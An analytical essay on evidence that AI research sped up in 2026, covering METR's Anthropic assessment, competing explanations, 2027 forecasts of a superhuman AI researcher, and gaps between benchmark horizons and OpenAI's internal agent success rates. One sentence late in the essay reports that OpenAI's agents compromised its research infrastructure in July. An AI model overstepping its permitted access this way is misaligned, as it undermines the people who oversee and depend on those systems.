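The simplest alternative to a faster trend is a one-time jump from training a bigger model. Anthropic's spring results supported this explanation. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend for models up to Opus 4.6, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, released later, was about 1 point above the same trend, which is within the margin of error. If Anthropic's research had sped up in general, smaller models such as Opus 4.7 should have improved faster too.

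But a jump of that size is too small to explain the whole estimate. If Anthropic had continued to gain 15.5 points a year and Mythos had added a one-off 5.8, the company would have gained 21.3 points in the year from October 2025, or 1.4 times the old amount. A straight line fitted through a step in the middle of the data exaggerates the slope, so METR's method might have given about 1.6, which is near the bottom of METR's interval. The jump would have to be between 9 and 14 points to produce a ratio of 1.9.

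The scores of unreleased models are stronger evidence that the speed-up was more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores kept climbing steeply after the jump. Including the newest of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

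METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. An unusually large training run would be the obvious reason for a one-off jump, and Todd had earlier suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might reflect an unsustainable rise in computing power. METR's statement is evidence against that explanation, but readers can't see the compute figures.

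A jump and a faster slope could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. When dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models and allowed a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay started the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and the months it takes to train its successor.

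This reanalysis shows only that the points are compatible with a jump. A line that can include a jump will nearly always fit a handful of points better than one that can't. dprkay still finds a jump hard to avoid, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. If Mythos used no more computing power than the trend predicted, Anthropic must have given Opus 4.7 substantially less.

The Opus models then caught up. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models, so one of the two rates has to change soon. Anthropic may have used Mythos to train the smaller models, which would temporarily speed up their progress. dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 and one of the internal models are already close to the Mythos trend line.

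dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is in effect an upward curve. But dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large, and that the apparent pattern might be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### What to expect from the next models

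These accounts differ more about the next year than about the last one. The table starts from the latest score and uses an assumed old rate of 15.5 points a year. The last row shows the case where AI keeps speeding up research enough to double the pace again over the year.

| Account | Current pace, points a year | Gain in 6 months | Gain in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump alone | 15.5 | 8 | 16 |
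| A jump and a faster slope | 25 | 13 | 25 |
| A faster slope alone | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| A slope that keeps getting steeper | 29 and rising | 17 | 42 |

A return to the old rate should be visible by the middle of 2027, when scores would be five to nine points below the other forecasts. The two middle accounts are much harder to tell apart, because they differ by only two points after six months, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on its index extends about three points either way. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since both imply that Anthropic will progress at least 1.6 times as fast as it used to.

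A steeper slope matters far more than a one-time jump. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But after six months, the compounding forecast is only about three points above the straight line, so the index might not show clearly whether the acceleration is compounding until most of that year has passed.

### Whether AI is the cause

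Whether the pace will keep rising depends on what caused the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which better models do more of Anthropic's research, which produces better models sooner. A bigger training run would give a one-time gain, but this loop could sustain the faster rate or increase it.

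Anthropic's programmers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this makes researchers more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, because AI can easily write verbose code. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues dispute.

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the rate of AI progress, since experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a fourfold increase in staff speed as enough to nearly double overall progress, as it would be if progress grew with the square root of staff speed. Redwood Research guessed in the spring that AI made staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by the square-root rule speeds up progress by a factor of only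 about 1.2. That is consistent with the factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

METR's figures imply a much larger effect by the autumn. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. By the same square-root rule, staff would have to work about three times as fast, nearly double the spring estimate. This is possible, given how much the models improved over those months, but it is a large change to infer from the published evidence.

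The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. This explanation doesn't require AI systems to have done any of the research. When the Epoch index sped up in 2024, the change came almost entirely from OpenAI, which led the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not yet good enough.

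On this view, each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. Anthropic took the lead because it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective speed-ups. Todd describes a similar effect in AI companies' combined revenue, whose growth rate has been rising partly because fast-growing Anthropic makes up a growing share.

METR's account partly agrees with nostalgebraist's. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% refers only to the present. If both are right, reinforcement learning started the speed-up and AI assistance took over later. A single straight line since October 2025 then describes two different processes, and a forecaster can't assume that the process behind the first half will continue.

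The interviews don't settle the question. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted.

Other companies' results would be better evidence. If coding agents are the cause, companies with similarly good agents should also speed up, whereas a late boost from reinforcement learning would be specific to Anthropic. But a jump at another company could have a different cause. After METR reported a jump in OpenAI's pretraining results on 24 November, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed research producing results at once could explain most of it.

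### What could slow the loop

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so only the conclusion is public.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models provide more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. He thinks the assessment shows the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.

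Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage, where a shortage of computing power could hold research back. If experiments take up half the time in a research project and AI can't shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace. Davidson argues that a speed-up of about two without a bottleneck rules out the strictest views about this limit, but not a limit that applies a little later, which he always found more plausible. His argument assumes that AI labour caused most of the speed-up. If reinforcement learning did, the lack of a bottleneck so far is weaker evidence against those strict views.

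Reinforcement learning is a reason to think that, in the third stage, a given research effort now brings more progress than it used to. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the faster pace has to raise their estimate of at least one stage. Someone who accepts it but doubts that AI added much labour should instead conclude that progress has become easier to make.

Some of the limits are financial. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may not be able to double again. Spending on AI use per researcher can't keep doubling every few months either, though cheaper models and less wasteful use would delay that limit.

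### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human ones without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down. It gives METR's assessment as the biggest single reason.

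Only the first step of the update comes directly from measured scores.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times the old rate | Benchmark scores, mostly from internal tests |
| Overall pace of progress | About 2 times | METR's judgement, partly from redacted evidence |
| Share caused by AI | About 80% | METR's guess |
| Speed-up caused by AI | 1.7 times | Calculation from the pace and the share |
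| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Several models and the forecasters' judgement |

Uncertainty in the second step alone produces a wide range of estimates. With the same 80% share, a pace of 1.3 implies that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2, and a pace of 3 implies a factor of 2.4. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, the same group had estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

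They then applied several methods to forecast the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
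| Keep only runs of the group's older model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods agree on 2027, but they are not independent, because they draw on the same few sources about the same company. The forecast from staff reports also relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be overstated. METR's May review had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

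The straight-line method is the most informative because it doesn't assume any further acceleration. It measures progress in research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, and extends the recent rate until AI reaches the required level. From November 2026, that takes 8 to 10 months. If Anthropic's pace were really 1.4 times the old one instead of 2, covering the same distance would take 11 to 14 months, until between October 2027 and January 2028. The date therefore depends less on the disputed ratio than on how close today's models are to the goal, and that distance comes from the group's model. (A smaller speed-up might also mean that the models are further away than the group thinks.)

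The February 2027 forecast deserves the least weight. Before METR's assessment, even the group's most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecast uses only the runs that reached that speed-up. In those runs AI improves itself fastest, so they also reach the goal soon. If the model was wrong for another reason, such as a late boost from reinforcement learning, those runs describe the wrong process. Requiring the runs to also match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, gave a later date. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

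Mowshowitz considers the new forecasts sensible but thinks that anyone who changed their mind a lot had made a mistake earlier. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, and the companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. Forecasters who had discounted those statements had a reason to, since a company about to sell shares benefits from seeming to progress quickly. METR's access made the claim more credible, even though its evidence remained mostly secret.

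The forecast also goes further than METR's finding about well-specified tasks. A superhuman researcher would have to choose problems, judge unclear results and run long projects. In METR's own tests in November, AI systems were weak at designing new evaluations. The index doesn't measure those research skills directly, so the group's model has to infer them.

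## Whether benchmark trends predict work inside AI laboratories

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that a company whose models' scores rise quickly on an index is also getting much more research out of those models. OpenAI has published figures that allow a partial check of this assumption. Its researchers give real work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and act on the results, and the company estimates how often the agents succeed.

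### How OpenAI scores its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports how often AI agents succeeded at tasks from January to July. The tasks were whatever people in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers, asked agents to do. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people where it can.

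OpenAI counted only tasks for which the classifier could find a clear outcome. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 succeeded, 47 failed and 13 were unclear. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%, depending on how many of the unclear tasks succeeded. The tasks with clear outcomes may also be easier, since tasks that are hard to judge are often hard to complete.

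OpenAI omitted from its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With exactly 50 independent sessions, a success rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so small movements on such a chart are weak evidence of real change.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

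OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success almost tripled for the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold for the longer ones. These rates also exclude useful work that succeeded with human help. Counting it would have more than doubled the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours in the months covered by the September report.

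### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI's agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of … research tasks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

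With differences this large, the overall success rate can change just because researchers delegate different kinds of work. In this invented example, researchers delegate only those two kinds.

| | Share that is run checks | Success on run checks | Success on inference code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| Same agents, easier mix | 50% | 79% | 25% | 52% |
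| Better agents, harder mix | 5% | 90% | 33% | 36% |

In the second row, the score rises by 16 points only because researchers have learned what the agents are good at. In the third row, the agents have improved at both kinds of work, but the score is unchanged. Grouping tasks by length helps only partly, because it puts a three-hour check in the same group as a three-hour coding task.

The mix of tasks at OpenAI did change, probably both toward work that agents do well and toward harder work. In January, agents' output was mostly research and infrastructure code. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, which resembles the work agents do best. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks. The median researcher's daily use of computing, at list prices, grew from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400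 in October, so many of October's tasks were probably ones that nobody would have given an agent in March. OpenAI accepts that better delegation might explain part of the rise.

A fairer trend would combine the success rates for each kind of work, with each kind weighted by its share of the work in March. It would still miss changes within each kind, such as researchers moving from simple bugs to difficult ones.

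### Google and Anthropic

Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, though people remain involved, and that the research process has not sped up significantly from end to end. Both findings can be true if the automated parts weren't limiting the pace of research.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Weighted by human working time, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure. The 26% is a share of all work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the work people chose to delegate.

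### Naam's comparison

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to test benchmark forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He was already a sceptic. Two months earlier, he had argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that runaway AI self-improvement was not imminent.

Like Ho and colleagues, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons. He uses horizons at 80% success. He converts the scores of the models OpenAI and Google use so that he can compare each company's internal results with a projection for its own models.

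The comparison also needs a time horizon for real work, and OpenAI's two October figures give a rough one. In log-odds, the success rate is −0.16 for tasks of about 2.8 hours (the middle of the shorter range on a logarithmic scale) and −0.62 for tasks twice as long, so each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. An 80% success rate is +1.39 in log-odds, which is 1.55 above the first figure, or about 3.4 doublings (1.55 / 0.46). Halving 2.8 hours 3.4 times gives an 80% horizon of roughly 16 minutes. Naam's central estimates work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

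The projected horizons, both between six and seven hours, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam also projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available from any company on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This projection deserves less weight because a fair comparison requires an 80% horizon, and 26.7 hours looks far too long for one. METR found about 27 hours in November, but at 50% success. The longest 80% horizon METR had reported by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. If that horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from the model's release in April, it would have reached seven or eight hours by September, much closer to the projections for OpenAI's and Google's own models.

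The gap also shrinks at a lower success rate. The two October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours for OpenAI's agents, and METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is 12 times that. This ratio is rough because OpenAI's researchers weren't necessarily using the best models in METR's tests, but the 33-fold gap clearly applies to 80% reliability rather than to AI ability in general.

### Three objections

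Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, the first being that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion from index points to hours is uncertain. But if five points correspond to one doubling, as they roughly did when the index was new, the index would have to be off by 25 points to explain a 33-fold gap, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview doesn't depend on the index and is still 15 times OpenAI's internal horizon, so a better index might halve the gap but wouldn't close it.

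Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. This is a good reason to distrust the ratio of 133. The highest ECI score on 1 September belonged to Claude Fable 5, so that ratio divides a projection for a Claude model by the results of OpenAI's agents. It therefore combines the gap between companies with the gap between benchmarks and work. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem.

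OpenAI's success rates don't show how large the gap between the projected and internal horizons is at Anthropic. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's on the index, and they may also be better at messy work. But a better Claude would raise both horizons, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce the ratio between them. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing success rates like OpenAI's, and Naam calls its secrecy irresponsible.

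People have completed most of METR's tasks, so METR knows that they can be done, but some requests in an AI laboratory may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them, and an ordinary one would have no 80% horizon.

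The two October figures indicate roughly how much this could matter. The table shows the results of removing an assumed share of impossible tasks, recalculating the success rates and repeating the fit. The last column shows Naam's ratio of 33 reduced in proportion.

| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon on the rest | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 21 |
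| 20% | 44 minutes | 12 |

So impossible tasks could plausibly explain a factor of two or three, assuming they are equally common among short and long tasks. Errors in the estimated human times would add to the effect. They mix hard tasks with easy ones, which makes success appear to fall more slowly with task length, and extrapolating that flatter curve back to 80% success gives too short a horizon. Together these problems could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

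### Levels that are too high

Naam claims that benchmarks overstate both how much useful work AI can do today and how fast that ability is growing. A forecaster should consider these claims separately.

If the horizon for real work is always 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate. The real-work horizon then reaches any given length about five doublings after the benchmark horizon does, or 18 months at METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling. The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, similarly argues that even if its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, its trend would still predict that in under a decade agents will be able to do many software tasks that take humans days or weeks.

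The evidence for the claim about levels is fairly strong. The gap appears at two companies and remains after the corrections above. METR's own tests also support the claim. Agents do worse when the scoring covers a whole piece of work, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

However, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes understates how useful the agents are. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, and needs 15 minutes to check the result. On average this saves 0.46 × 180 − 15, or about 68 minutes, even if every failure is worthless. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that respondents consider the agents useful for more than 12-minute jobs. If checking took an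 hour and a half, delegating the same task would save no time, so the agents' value depends heavily on how easy their mistakes are to spot.

### Growth that may be too fast

The claim about growth matters more for extrapolation. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted, and concludes that the gap is widening. Applying the same rough fit to the success rates for March and October gives a separate check over a slightly longer period.

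| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages give a growth rate not far below METR's at 50% success, but only about a fifth of METR's at 80%. Success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon. Naam may be right that agents are becoming more capable much faster than they are becoming reliable. For someone who needs 80% reliability, going from 12-minute tasks to 40-hour ones would take a little over three years if the horizon doubled every five months, and about twelve years if it doubled every 19 months.

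But the slow rate is much less certain than the fast one. All four success rates are below 50%, so the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. If the October rates were 47% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes, almost double its March level. If they were 45% and 36%, it would be 9 minutes, and reliability would seem to have fallen. The same changes move the 50% horizon only between about 2.0 and 2.4 hours. Success rates on tasks of 10 or 20 minutes would give a much more precise estimate of the 80% horizon.

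June to October is also a short and unusual period. At METR's rate, it is long enough for little more than one doubling, and a modest shift in what researchers delegate could hide that. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions, and teams had to change how they worked. Some agents may have failed afterwards at tasks they could have done in June, only because they no longer had the access they needed.

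Google's October figure alone isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. The claim that real work is falling further behind benchmarks is therefore based on a few months of data from one company.

Other measures of real work have risen quickly, but they don't give a comparable rate. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steeper, but a share that starts near zero can multiply quickly, so the rise is weak evidence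 about the next doubling.

OpenAI could test the growth claim directly by saving a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, along with the code as it was then, and giving those tasks to each new model. The mix of tasks would stay the same, and impossible tasks would lower every model's score equally. Repeating the test every few months would show whether success on real work rises in step with the index.
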